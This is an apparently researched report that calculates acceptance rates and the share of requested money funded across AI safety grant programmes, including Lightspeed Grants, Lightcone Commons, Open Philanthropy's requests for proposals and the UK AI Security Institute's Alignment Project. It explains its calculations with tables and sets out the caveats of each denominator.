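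There appear to be no published application counts for any of these rounds. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021), a notice encouraging people to apply, mentions a "relatively high acceptance rate" without giving a number. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was a recommender in 2021 and 2024. His *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024) reports more than twice as many applications in 2024 as in 2021, and consistently better ones. If the 2024 round had no more proposals than the 2025 round, the 2021 round had fewer than 60. His *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) reports still more high-quality applications in 2025.

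Zvi also writes in his 2024 post that most SFF applicants "did not make the cut" for his own list of charities to consider. This is not evidence that SFF rejected most of them.

SFF does not appear to have published the total amount requested in any round, including 2025, so the share of requested money it funded cannot be calculated. That share would be hard to interpret anyway, because a recommender can decide that an applicant could use more or less than it requested, and the software uses the recommender's curve.

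## Lightspeed Grants and Lightcone Commons

Unlike the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), Lightspeed Grants published how much money applicants requested in its 2023 round, so its figures show both the acceptance rate and the share of requested money it granted for the same applications. It funded about 16% of requests, but granted only about 6% of the money applicants normally sought and 3% of the most they said they could use.

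### The 2023 round

Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, ran Lightspeed Grants with Jaan Tallinn as the main funder. The announced budget was $5 million, and the application window was 30 days. Individuals could apply without a charitable sponsor, and applicants could request from $5,000 to $5 million. The organisers expected the form to take an hour or two. About five evaluators divided the money using a version of the S-process.

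Oliver Habryka, who organised the round, reported about 600 requests. Default requests totalled about $150 million and maximum requests about $350 million, for averages of about $250,000 and $583,000. He described the distribution as somewhat heavy-tailed, with a minority of large requests making up much of the total, so the typical applicant probably asked for less than $250,000.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) included Lightspeed's recommendations in its announcement for the second half of that year. The list has 95 entries with a Lightspeed amount. These add up to $9.62 million, which matches the announcement's total for Lightspeed, so the list is probably complete.

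| Measure, Lightspeed 2023 (calculated) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, desk rejections counted | 95 ÷ about 600 | about 16% |
| Average recommendation | $9.62 million ÷ 95 | about $101,000 |
| Median recommendation | middle of the 95 entries | about $55,000 |

The rate would be 17% with 550 requests and 15% with 650. The rate also depends on how the organisers counted grants. For three entries, an earlier Speculation Grant replaced the whole Lightspeed recommendation, and for a fourth it replaced $55,000 of the recommendation. Excluding those amounts leaves 92 recipients and $9.17 million in grants, and lowers the acceptance rate to about 15%. Some applicants also appear more than once, such as Van Nostrand, whose name is on three entries.

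The average recommendation was about 40% of the average default request. Lightspeed evidently cut some budgets, because five recommendations were below $5,000, the smallest request the round invited, and two of those were for $1,000. The list doesn't include the accepted applicants' original requests, so it doesn't show how common these cuts were.

Lightspeed made its recommendations in two tranches, which show how extra money affects the two ratios differently.

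| | First tranche | Both tranches |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 68 | 95 |
| Total recommended | $5.67 million | $9.62 million |
| Acceptance rate (calculated) | 11% | 16% |
| Funded share of default requests (calculated) | 3.8% | 6.4% |

The second tranche increased the total by 70% but the number of recipients by 40%. About half of the new money went to 27 new recipients, and the rest topped up grants to 51 of the original 68. Because the evaluators also wanted to give more to projects they had already chosen, applicants' chances of being funded rose by less than the budget did.

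Lightspeed's amounts can understate how much support an applicant received. Eleven of the 95 entries also show a recommendation from the SFF's own round, in which the recommenders took Lightspeed's decisions into account to avoid giving anyone too much. The Center for AI Safety received $16,154 from Lightspeed but $893,000 through the SFF. The LTFF received $197,659 from Lightspeed and would have passed that money on in its own grants, so adding Lightspeed's and the LTFF's totals would count it twice.

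The 16% rate also covers work outside AI safety. Recipients included a vegan nutrition project ($60,000) and three teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism ($405,000 in total). For about seven in ten entries, the list did not state the grant's purpose, which was to be announced later, so AI safety grants cannot be reliably separated from the others using the list.

### Three denominators

Before the round ended, Habryka estimated that he had identified $15 million to $20 million in requested grants that met the funding bar he had used in previous SFF rounds and at the LTFF. He guessed that with more time he could have found another $5 million to $10 million. He expected the round to distribute between $5 million and $10 million, and it ended up distributing close to $10 million.

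| Denominator | Amount | Share covered by $9.62 million (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum requests | about $350 million | 2.7% |
| Default requests | about $150 million | 6.4% |
| Grants Habryka first judged above the bar | $15–20 million | 48–64% |
| The same, plus those he might have found with more time | $20–30 million | 32–48% |

The first two rows compare the money available with the amounts applicants requested. Default requests are better for comparing with other funders, since most applicants would presumably have been satisfied with the amount they normally sought. Removing a single $5 million request, the largest the round invited, would raise the share only from 6.4% to 6.6%, so a few very large requests don't explain why it is low.

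The last two rows compare the money available with what Habryka, an experienced evaluator, wanted to fund. They help show whether the round had enough money for good projects, but they are little use for estimating an applicant's chances, because applicants did not know whether he considered them above the bar. By his first estimate, even with an unlimited budget he would have granted only 10% to 13% of the money in default requests at that bar, or at most 20% including grants he might have found later.

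Habryka's estimate is useful because few grantmakers have said how much they would have funded with more money. But the "half to two thirds" derived from it is less reliable than it looks. Other evaluators directed part of the $9.62 million, and some of their choices were probably not on his list, so the round probably covered less of it than the table suggests. Another evaluator could have set a different bar for funding, and Habryka did not say which applications he had counted or how much he would have given each. He was also recruiting more funders for the round, which gave him a reason to emphasise good projects that lacked money, although he openly presented the figures as guesses.

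### How 3% of the money became 3% of applications

A rejected applicant posted the round's figures online. Lightspeed had planned to distribute $5 million and had received $150 million in default requests, so the applicant concluded that it could fund only about 3% of applications.

The 3.3% figure ($5 million divided by $150 million) is a share of money, not of requests. At the average default request of $250,000, $5 million would have paid for 20 grants, or about 3% of requests. Lightspeed recommended 95 grants, almost five times as many.

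The difference arose because the round distributed nearly twice its announced budget and its average recommendation was much smaller than the average request. Even the first tranche, only slightly larger than the original $5 million, went to 68 recipients, or 11% of requests.

The mistake is easy to miss because the final figures also give roughly 3%. The $9.62 million total is 2.7% of maximum requests, although the applicant's figure used a different numerator and denominator. Neither percentage is the acceptance rate, which was about one in six. A researcher who took 3% as the chance of success might have decided that a two-hour application wasn't worth the effort.

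### Lightcone Commons

Lightspeed appears to have run only one round. In 2026 Lightcone Infrastructure launched a larger platform, and *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) described it as a way for several donors to share applications, evaluators and costs. The first round was expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million, and Habryka hoped to distribute similar amounts every three months after that. Applications for the first round closed on 23 August, with recommendations due around 23 October.

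The Lightcone Commons form has four required sections: what the applicant is working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and the logistical details. Applicants can structure the first three however they like and can edit the application after submitting it. This probably makes applying easier, but it could make it harder to total the amounts requested. Lightspeed's totals came from separate default and maximum requests, but a Lightcone Commons applicant may describe several possible budgets or revise the budget before evaluators read it.

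Funders could join or leave at any time, so Habryka's expected total depended on a tentative list.

| Funder | Amount listed for the first round |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if other funders gave $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5 million |
| Two anonymous donors | at least $3 million and at least $2 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2 million |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | about $2 million |
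| Two named individuals | about $300,000 together |
| Total (calculated) | about $24.3 million |

The other donors' $14.3 million was enough to meet Tallinn's condition. But if Moskovitz had withdrawn, the rest would have had about $9.3 million, and Tallinn's $10 million would have been in doubt. Losing one donor could have reduced the round from about $24 million to about $9 million, which would have lowered the acceptance rate even if the applications were the same.

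Donors also pay fees of up to 5% on top of their grants, 2% for the evaluators and 3% for the platform. At the full rate, $20 million in grants costs them $21 million. The share of requested money that was granted should be calculated from the $20 million, since recipients don't receive the fees.

### What an acceptance rate would count

The platform dropped the SFF's requirement that applicants normally win a Speculation Grant before the main round. Habryka also stopped expecting every evaluator to look at every application. Staff read each application as it arrives and give it ratings of one to five stars, subject tags and a score from Pangram, a tool for detecting AI-written text. Evaluators can then concentrate on the areas they know.

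These changes should make Lightcone Commons' acceptance rate look lower than the SFF's, even if both fund the same projects. Lightcone Commons will count the kind of application that the SFF turns away before evaluation, so the SFF's 73% rate for 2025 is a poor guide to an applicant's chances on the new platform.

It may also be impossible to calculate a rate that excludes desk rejections. A low star rating doesn't formally reject an application, but evaluators may skip applications with low ratings, as well as good ones outside their field. Zvi, an evaluator in the first round, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he would by default not evaluate anything outside his core interests. He had found the SFF's 2026 workload too much to keep track of. Specialisation should give the remaining applications more attention, but an unusual project could go without a full evaluation if no evaluator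 covers its subject.

The number of grants is also hard to interpret. Evaluators can recommend organisations that never applied, and a grant to one of these would add to the numerator of the acceptance rate but not to the denominator. The denominator may also include people who never filled in the platform's form, because the platform imported the LTFF's applications and those from two other sites, Manifund and grantmaking.ai. Lightcone Commons' *Apply* also warns that the platform may merge several applications from one organisation and let the organisation decide how to split the money, so five submissions could become one application and one grant.

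Quick grants can be counted twice. A donor can give a "direct grantor" a budget for making grants between rounds. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round allocates the project $50,000, the first $10,000 of that allocation goes back to the grantor's budget. The project receives $50,000 in total, but adding the quick grant to the round's allocation would give $60,000. Habryka planned to limit quick grants in the first round, then expand them until most successful applicants received at least part of their money within two weeks.

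### First-round results

By mid-November 2026, Lightcone Commons had announced that the first round's grants were decided and posted a report on them.

| | Lightspeed, 2023 | Lightcone Commons, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Money expected | $5 million | $15–25 million |
| Applications | about 600 | not found |
| Money requested | about $150 million (default), $350 million (maximum) | not found |
| Money recommended | $9.62 million | not found |
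| Applications accepted | 95 | not found |

At Lightspeed's average of $101,000, $15 million to $25 million would pay for roughly 150 to 250 grants. This is a rough guide, since the new platform may attract more established organisations with larger budgets. Habryka was describing the platform's general approach when he wrote of soliciting "thousands of applications", so the phrase is not a basis for calculating the first round's acceptance rate.

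Later rounds will be harder to compare with Lightspeed's. The platform now accepts applications continuously. The next recommendations are due around 23 January 2027, and Habryka hopes to run monthly rounds after that. Evaluators are to update an existing ranking each round instead of starting again, so an application that fails in one round may succeed in a later one. Dividing each round's grants by all the applications under consideration would then understate an applicant's eventual chance of success, because it would count the same application several times.

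## Open Philanthropy's requests for proposals

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave $157 million through its technical AI safety team in 2025, across more than 200 grants, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). That is more than four times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended in its whole 2025 round. However, Coefficient Giving publishes less about its applicants than SFF does. It does not appear to have published how many applications it received for this money, or how many people responded to the large open call that helped it spend so much.

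The only breakdown of outcomes for an Open Philanthropy request for proposals seems to be from 2022. It covers 94 applications for community-building projects, only some of them related to AI.

### The 2025 call for technical research

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy issued a request for proposals (RFP), a public call for applications on stated subjects, covering 21 areas of technical AI safety research. It wrote in the original announcement, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, that it expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months and had "substantially more" available, depending on the quality of the applications.

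Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest (EOI), which Open Philanthropy aimed to answer within two weeks. It then invited the applicants it wanted to investigate further to submit a full proposal with research plans, a timeline and a budget. Small grants would usually require only the proposal and a short video call, while larger grants needed more discussion. Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal.

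A call with two stages has at least three success rates. If a funder receives 1,000 expressions of interest, invites 250 full proposals and funds 100 of them, it invites 25% of applicants to the second stage, funds 40% of those it invites and funds 10% of all applicants.

| Measure (hypothetical call) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EOIs invited to the second stage | 250 ÷ 1,000 | 25% |
| Full proposals funded | 100 ÷ 250 | 40% |
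| EOIs funded | 100 ÷ 1,000 | 10% |

Only the 10% rate includes everyone who applied, so it is the most comparable to the Lightspeed Grants and Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) rates that include desk rejections. It probably still overstates how competitive the 2025 call was, because Open Philanthropy deliberately set a low bar for submitting an EOI.

Open Philanthropy asked for budgets at the second stage. Unless the expression of interest (EOI) form also asked for an amount, the total requested would leave out applicants rejected at the first stage. The share of requested money that was funded would then look higher than at a funder that collects budgets from all applicants.

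A single acceptance rate would also hide differences between subjects. Open Philanthropy starred eight of the 21 areas as ones it especially wanted to fund, including control evaluations, which test whether misaligned AI systems could get around human oversight. It set a high bar for three others, including new approaches to aligning AI systems far more capable than people. It also set a high bar for EOIs submitted after the 15 April deadline. A researcher who applied on time in a starred area probably had better odds than the overall rate would suggest.

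Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published what it learned from the call about demand for funding. The CEO's letter and later staff posts do not give the number of EOIs, invitations or grants, or the total spent through the call.

### Grant totals without application counts

Three sources give totals for the technical team as a whole. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025) gives $40 million for 2024 and, before the year had ended, over $140 million for 2025. The CEO's letter gives $46 million and $157 million for the same years. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from MATS, a research training programme that places fellows with the team, gives more than $150 million for 2025. The letter's figures are probably the most complete.

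None of these is a total for the RFP, although according to the letter, the call helped to more than triple the team's giving. If the team's other grants had stayed at their 2024 level, the call would have accounted for about $111 million ($157 million minus $46 million), nearly three times the planned $40 million. This rough estimate would be too high if renewals and other grants also grew, as they probably did, since the team tripled its staff. It could also be too low, because the 2024 total included about $25 million for tests of AI agents' capabilities, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*, and much of that spending may not have continued.

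The number of grants has the same limitation. Luke Muehlhauser, whose team makes AI governance grants, describes three routes to funding in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026). Some grants start with a proposal, often through an RFP. Others renew support for existing grantees. For the rest, staff identify a gap, look for someone to found a project that would fill it, and help that person start. Dividing all 200 or more technical grants by the number of EOIs would therefore overstate the RFP's acceptance rate, since many recipients may never have submitted an EOI.

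Muehlhauser also wrote that the AI teams had shifted towards the third route. He expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026, but much of this may go to projects that never applied to an open call.

Entries in Open Philanthropy's public grants database list the recipient, amount and purpose, and some also identify the call. For example, Open Philanthropy recorded that a $22,450 grant to AI Safety Hungary came through its request for work that builds capacity to address AI risks. The entry for a $30,000 grant to Virtue AI, for prizes at a research competition, gives a general focus area but no call. Counting the entries that identify a particular call would give a minimum number of grants for that call.

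However, the database contains only funded projects, so even an exact count of grants would not give an acceptance rate without the number of applications. If 100 grants came from the 2025 technical call, the rate would be 20% with 500 expressions of interest and 5% with 2,000.

The database also can't show how much applicants originally wanted. Jake Mendel, one of the team's grantmakers, describes a researcher who asked for $10,000 to run an experiment. Mendel encouraged more ambitious plans, and the researcher and a colleague eventually received $1 million to start something new. The grant was 100 times the first request, but presumably about the full amount sought in the final plan. Mendel spends most of his time trying to attract and improve proposals, so the amounts requested from this team partly reflect its own advice.

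### The 2022 count of community-building applications

In 2021 Open Philanthropy opened a call for outreach and community-building projects that might improve the long-term future. Rose (2022), in *[AMA] Open Philanthropy is still seeking proposals for outreach and community-building projects*, published the results a year later. The call covered efforts to bring people into AI safety research, but also magazines, essay contests and translations. As in the later technical call, applicants started with a short submission, here a project description of under 750 words.

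The call had received 94 applications, or 93 according to another line in the same post. About 24 seemed unrelated to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, or to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. Of the other 70, Open Philanthropy funded 25, rejected 28 and referred 15 to the LTFF or the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which supports community building. It was still evaluating one, and another applicant had apparently withdrawn.

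| Applications counted (rates calculated) | Calculation | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| All applications | 25 ÷ 94 | 27% |
| All except those that seemed unrelated | 25 ÷ 70 | 36% |
| Only those funded or rejected | 25 ÷ 53 | 47% |

The LTFF manager who called a rate of about 50% normal cited the last of these, 25 of 53, as a comparable rate that excluded desk rejections. But the 53 excludes 41 applications, and only the unrelated ones, about 24, resemble desk rejections. The other 17 are the 15 referrals, the withdrawn application and the one still under evaluation. Excluding only the unrelated applications gives a rate of 36%, well below the LTFF's 50%, although the LTFF may also have left some referred or withdrawn applications out of its figure.

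Leaving out the referrals is reasonable when measuring Open Philanthropy's own acceptance rate, but applicants would benefit more from knowing what share of the 70 received money from anyone. Ignoring the two unresolved cases, that share could be between 36%, if both other funds rejected every referral, and 57% (40 of 70), if they accepted all 15. The 15 referrals may also appear in the other funds' application counts.

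The 25 grants totalled more than $5 million, an average of over $200,000 each. Rose does not say how much the applicants requested. He says that the number and quality of applications, rather than the money available, limited the programme, so the 28 rejections are not evidence that the budget ran out.

### Governance and later calls

Open Philanthropy's call for AI governance work opened in 2024. In *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP*, staff said they were uncertain how much interest it would attract. The call closed on 25 January 2026 with a note thanking applicants, which did not include the number of applicants.

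| Call | Money | Applications | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community building, 2021 to August 2022 | over $5 million granted | 94 | 25 |
| Benchmarks for AI agents, closed July 2024 | $25 million granted | not found | not found |
| AI governance, 2024 to January 2026 | no total found | not found | not found |
| Technical AI safety, 2025 | about $40 million planned | not found | not found |
| AI for forecasting and reasoning, closed February 2026 | no total found | not found | not found |
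| Global health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI, closed August 2026 | $10–30 million planned | not found | not found |

The $25 million figure for benchmarks comes from Coefficient Giving's closing notice for that call. The last call in the table overlaps only partly with AI safety. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), a notice for the university's researchers, describes the call's subject as the effects of AI on health and wellbeing, especially in low- and middle-income countries.

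Even a published count for the governance call would need careful interpretation, because the process had three steps: an expression of interest meant to take no more than an hour, a full proposal that took two to six hours, and an investigation by a grantmaker. An applicant invited to write a full proposal could still be rejected at either of the later steps.

Open Philanthropy preferred that other funders support projects needing less than $200,000 a year, but it welcomed applications to this call from small projects that other funders had already rejected. Such applications would probably have lowered the acceptance rate. More than 20 other philanthropists were also interested in hearing about promising proposals. If one of them funded a project, the grant might not appear in Open Philanthropy's database, even though the applicant had succeeded.

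### When the budget depends on the applications

SFF and Lightspeed worked from approximate budgets, but both exceeded them. Open Philanthropy's technical call had a planned budget that could grow if there were enough good applications. Its governance call had no minimum or maximum number of grants, and Open Philanthropy intended to support every application above its funding bar.

This changes what the acceptance rate measures. Suppose the average grant is $500,000 and one EOI in ten is good enough to fund. The table shows what happens if the number of EOIs doubles and their quality stays the same.

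| Hypothetical funder | 800 EOIs | 1,600 EOIs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of $40 million | 80 grants (10%) | 80 grants (5%) |
| Funds everything above its bar | 80 grants (10%) | 160 grants (10%), costing $80 million |
| Same bar, but staff can make only 120 grants | 80 grants (10%) | 120 grants (7.5%), costing $60 million |

The rate falls under a fixed budget because more applicants compete for the same money, but stays at 10% under a flexible budget, where it measures the share of EOIs that met the funder's standard. A low rate could then mean only that the funder attracted many weak or unsuitable EOIs. In the third case, good projects go unfunded even though there is money for them.

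Open Philanthropy's calls were probably closest to the third case. In late 2025 Mendel wrote that the technical team had only three grant investigators and that a lack of staff time often held it back. If those three had shared the year's grants equally, each would have made at least 67, or more than one a week. Muehlhauser cited staff time as the reason for closing the governance call, since finding founders for new projects takes much more work per dollar than responding to proposals.

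The acceptance rate for these calls could change if the funder worked faster, even with the same money and applicants. The CEO's letter says the organisation changed its approval process for the technical call so the team could make grants more quickly. Julian Hazell, another of its grantmakers, wrote in a June 2026 reply to Muehlhauser's post that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were requiring less rigorous investigations than a year earlier.

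Coefficient Giving's total budget still affects how strong a project must be to receive funding. The funder tries to spend so that an extra dollar would do about as much good in any of its funds, and the letter says funding still falls well short of the opportunities across its causes. With a larger budget, it might accept projects it now considers slightly too weak, which would raise the acceptance rate for the same set of applications.

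A flexible budget can also shrink after people have applied. Coefficient Giving stopped accepting applications to its call on AI for forecasting and reasoning on 7 February 2026. Eighteen days later, it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned, though it continued to evaluate the proposals it had received.

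## The UK AI Security Institute's grant programmes

Unlike Coefficient Giving, the UK AI Security Institute has published how many applications passed each stage of two of its grant programmes. Each programme funded fewer than one application in 13. Its statements about money are harder to interpret because it has described the same £27 million both as available for grants and as already awarded.

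### Two programmes, stage by stage

The Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. The UK AI Security Institute leads it for a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropic funders. The project's first round closed in September 2025. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, which the institute published in February 2026, reports that the programme received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

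The earlier Systemic AI Safety Grants funded research on protecting services such as healthcare, finance and transport from AI-related failures. The programme received over 300 applications, shortlisted 82 and made 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*.

| | Alignment Project, first round | Systemic AI Safety Grants |
|---|---|---|
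| Applications received | over 800 | over 300 |
| Shortlisted | 101 | 82 |
| Funded | 60 | 20 |
| Share of applications shortlisted (calculated) | at most about 13% | at most about 27% |
| Share of shortlist funded (calculated) | 59% | 24% |
| Acceptance rate, desk rejections counted (calculated) | at most 7.5% | at most 6.7% |
| Share of all rejections made before the shortlist (calculated) | at least about 94% | at least about 78% |

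If the institute rounded both application counts down to the nearest hundred, the acceptance rate was between 6.7% and 7.5% for the Alignment Project and between 5.0% and 6.7% for the Systemic grants. The institute has not published how many applications failed its eligibility checks, so the acceptance rates among eligible applications are unknown.

The 800 applications came from fewer than 800 applicants, with each institution submitting at least 1.7 on average. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) told researchers that they could submit several distinct proposals and set no limit on the number from each institution. It also encouraged people rejected for the institute's other grants to apply with the same research, so some projects may appear in more than one programme's total.

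Success rates probably also varied by country. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the 60 alignment projects came from eight countries, so applicants from about 34 countries won nothing. Many of those countries may have had only one or two applications. The Systemic programme also drew applications from abroad, but all 20 winning teams included a UK organisation, so overseas teams without a UK partner may have had little or no chance.

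### Reviewers and criteria

Both programmes rejected most unsuccessful applications before the shortlist, but the Systemic programme rejected many more after that stage than the Alignment Project did. This is partly because of how the institute designed the Alignment Project.

Alignment applicants first sent an expression of interest (EOI). After an eligibility check, the institute's "research sponsors", staff assigned to proposals in their field, judged each EOI on five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity to do the work. An application had to pass all five to succeed. The institute set no quota for the shortlist and told applicants that it would choose EOIs by how likely they were to win funding. If the sponsors judged this well, the second stage should have had a high success rate.

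The sponsors then helped the 101 shortlisted applicants improve their research plans, budgets and explanations of how their projects would reduce risks from AI. *The Alignment Project*, the UK government's official grant listing, allowed about four weeks for this. An independent panel assessed the full applications and made recommendations, and a selection board made the final decisions. The institute kept sponsors off the panel so that they would not argue for proposals they had helped to write. The 59% success rate therefore covers only proposals that had been shortlisted and had received expert help, and would be a poor guide for someone submitting a similar proposal without that help.

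The first stage was probably quick, since the timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the shortlisting decisions. Applications opened on 30 July, so sponsors could have started before the deadline, but many researchers submit close to it. The institute has not said how many sponsors shared the work or whether it kept to the timetable.

Two national research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the evaluation for the Systemic grants. More than 150 external reviewers produced the shortlist, enough for each application to be read three times with only about six applications per reviewer. An expert panel then judged the 82 shortlisted applications on merit and potential impact, and the institute chose the final 20. The institute has not said how many the panel recommended, so it is unclear which of them made most of the 62 late rejections.

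The amount of work behind a rejected application also differed. The Alignment Project's first stage was its most selective, so about 700 unsuccessful applicants had written only an EOI, while 41 had spent up to a month on a full proposal.

### Money available and money awarded

The Alignment Project launched with about £15 million. In August 2025, the institute told applicants that this was the total it could distribute. The February announcement added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. The government described this money as "now available" and said it was backing about 60 projects.

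By August 2026, the website for *The Alignment Project*, the UK AI Security Institute's grant programme, instead stated that over £27 million "were awarded to over 60 projects" in the first round.

The institute may have awarded a few more grants after February, which would explain why 60 projects became "over 60". But the £27 million in the later sentence may be the size of the whole fund rather than the amount awarded. The fund was already £27 million when the institute announced the first 60 awards, and the institute was then planning a second round, for which it could have kept some money back.

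The list of winners could settle this if it included amounts, but there appears to be no published figure for each award, nor a total calculated from them. The average therefore depends on an assumption:

| Assumed total for the 60 grants | Basis | Average grant (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| £15 million | launch budget only | £250,000 |
| £22 million | £27 million less £5 million of computing credits | £367,000 |
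| £27 million | the whole fund | £450,000 |

The middle row covers the case where part of the fund was not cash. The technology news site DIGIT reported at launch that the support included up to £5 million in cloud computing credits and venture capital from private funders. It is unclear whether the £15 million or the £27 million included the credits or the venture capital. For-profit applicants could receive an investment in exchange for shares rather than a grant.

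All three averages are within the programme's normal range of £50,000 to £1 million, so the range doesn't help to choose between them. The few individual amounts that are public are smaller than these averages. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI research institute, announced that two of its researchers would each receive $165,000 for one year (roughly £90,000 if the figure is in Canadian dollars), with an option to extend for another. Two awards out of 60 are too few to estimate the average. The money came through a Canadian research programme, so UK government spending records might not include it, and other awards could be hard to add up for the same reason.

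The institute normally pays grants monthly in arrears, after recipients report on agreed milestones, and it recommended that projects last six months to two years. Even if it had awarded the full £27 million in February 2026, some of that money might not reach recipients until 2028.

The Systemic grants had a similar gap between the money announced and the money awarded. Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research* reported a budget of up to £8.5 million, announced at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The 20 grants awarded were worth at most £200,000 each, so they total no more than £4 million, or 47% of the full budget. The full budget could have funded at least 42 grants. However, the institute later called this round "Phase 1", so it may have intended the rest for later phases.

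### The amount requested

Every EOI for the alignment programme had to include an estimated budget, so the institute should know roughly how much applicants requested in total. It does not appear to have published that figure, or the equivalent for the Systemic grants.

The range of permitted grant sizes is too wide to give a useful estimate of the total amount requested. If 800 applicants had each asked for the minimum of £50,000, requests would have totalled £40 million, and £27 million would have covered 68% of that amount. If each had asked for the maximum of £1 million, requests would have totalled £800 million, and £27 million would have covered 3.4%.

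Shortlisted applicants could also revise their budgets while working with their sponsors, so a published total of requested amounts would depend on which application stage it covered. The institute told applicants that a large request would not reduce their chances if they justified it, so they had less reason to ask for the minimum.

### Whether applications brought in more money

The Alignment Project's budget rose by 80% after applications closed, perhaps because funders were responding to strong demand, though the evidence for this is limited.

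OpenAI, the largest new contributor whose amount is public, gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million). It wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that the money would not change the selection process but would let the current round fund more "already-vetted, high-quality projects". By OpenAI's account, reviewers had therefore approved more good proposals than the earlier budget could cover.

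The £12 million increase may have paid for about 27 of the 60 grants, including about 12 funded by OpenAI's contribution. Without the increase, the programme would have funded about 33 projects, and its acceptance rate would have been at most 4.2%. These estimates assume that the grants used all £27 million and that the average grant would have been the same size with less money.

The applications may not have caused the increase. At the launch, before anyone had applied, the UK government was inviting other governments, companies and philanthropists to join the coalition. It might have raised the same amount with half as many applications. The institute had planned to notify applicants in November 2025 but did not announce the awards until February, alongside the new funding. It may have delayed some decisions until it knew its final budget, or held the announcement for the international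 AI summit in India that week.

Good proposals probably helped OpenAI decide to contribute, since it cited the large pool of reviewed proposals as a reason to trust the programme. But OpenAI was announcing its own donation, so it had good reason to describe the projects favourably. The result also does not show that money was still short after the increase, because the institute has not said whether the 41 shortlisted proposals it rejected failed on quality or narrowly missed out when the budget ran out.

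### The Challenge Fund

A third programme, the Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025 with a UK government budget of £5 million. It offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research on AI security and safety. It accepted applications continuously, and the UK AI Security Institute promised in *Grants* to make a shortlisting decision within two to four weeks of each application.

The UK AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* gives the only application count, which is over a hundred in the first three months. The institute invited people to "apply or re-apply", so later counts may include second attempts. The number of awards appears to be unpublished, so the acceptance rate is unknown. The budget could have paid for between 25 and 100 grants, depending on their size.

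The fund may have received many more applications after those three months. In *Our 2025 year in review*, published in December 2025, the institute's director, Adam Beaumont, wrote that the outside research programmes it had launched or expanded that year had attracted "thousands of proposals" (Beaumont, 2025). The three published counts add up to only about 1,200. Taken literally, "thousands" means at least 2,000, so some 800 more proposals would have gone to the Challenge Fund in its later months or to other programmes.

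### The second alignment round

When the UK AI Security Institute announced the first alignment grants in February 2026, it said that applications for the next round would open that summer. In March, the institute's *Our priority research areas* still included this plan. By August, the institute had updated the programme's website to say that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to run other academic grant programmes. No second round appears to have opened by early December.

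The institute gave no reason on the website. If it had awarded the full £27 million, a second round would have needed new contributions. Staffing is another possible explanation. In June, *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that researchers from the institute's alignment team had helped found Sequent, a non-profit that will develop its own alignment methods. The first round had relied on that team to support applicants and recipients, so losing some of its members would have made another round harder to run even with enough money.

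The change matters most to the applicants behind the 740 or more proposals rejected in the first round. The institute had told applicants that they could revise and resubmit in a future round, and some may have waited for one instead of applying elsewhere.

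## One-off open calls by foundations, companies and individuals

The UK's Alignment Project has run only once so far, and several private funders have also made grants through single calls or rounds held years apart. Those with published counts accepted 4% to 12% of applications.

| | Future of Life Institute, 2015 | Future of Life Institute, 2018 | FTX Future Fund open call, 2022 | OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants, 2024 | ACX Grants, 2025 |
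|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications received | about 300 | 181 | over 1,700 | not found | 654 |
| Applications accepted | 37 | 10 | 69 | not found | 42 |
| Acceptance rate, desk rejections counted (calculated) | about 12% | 5.5% | at most 4.1% | not found | 6.4% |
| Money requested | about $100 million | $47 million | not found | not found | not found |
| Money granted | $6.5–7 million | $2 million | $26–27 million | $10 million planned | $1.65 million for 39 of the 42 |
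| Funded share of money requested (calculated) | about 7% | 4.3% | not found | not found | not found |

### The Future of Life Institute, 2015 and 2018

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, ran what Open Philanthropy called the first formal request for proposals in AI safety. Elon Musk had given FLI $10 million, and it planned to spend about $6 million of that in the first round.

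The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) invited work on making AI "robust and beneficial", which included computer security, autonomous weapons, the labour market and summer schools. The 12% acceptance rate therefore covers some projects that a stricter AI safety funder would have screened out.

Applicants first sent a summary of 300 to 500 words, a CV and a rough budget, with a longer summary for anyone proposing a whole research centre. FLI received about 300 of these initial applications, requesting about $100 million in total, as its president, Max Tegmark, reported in *AI grant results* (2015). He wrote that FLI had invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals of up to 15 pages. In July he announced 37 winning teams and about $7 million in planned grants (Tegmark, *And the winners are…*, 2015).

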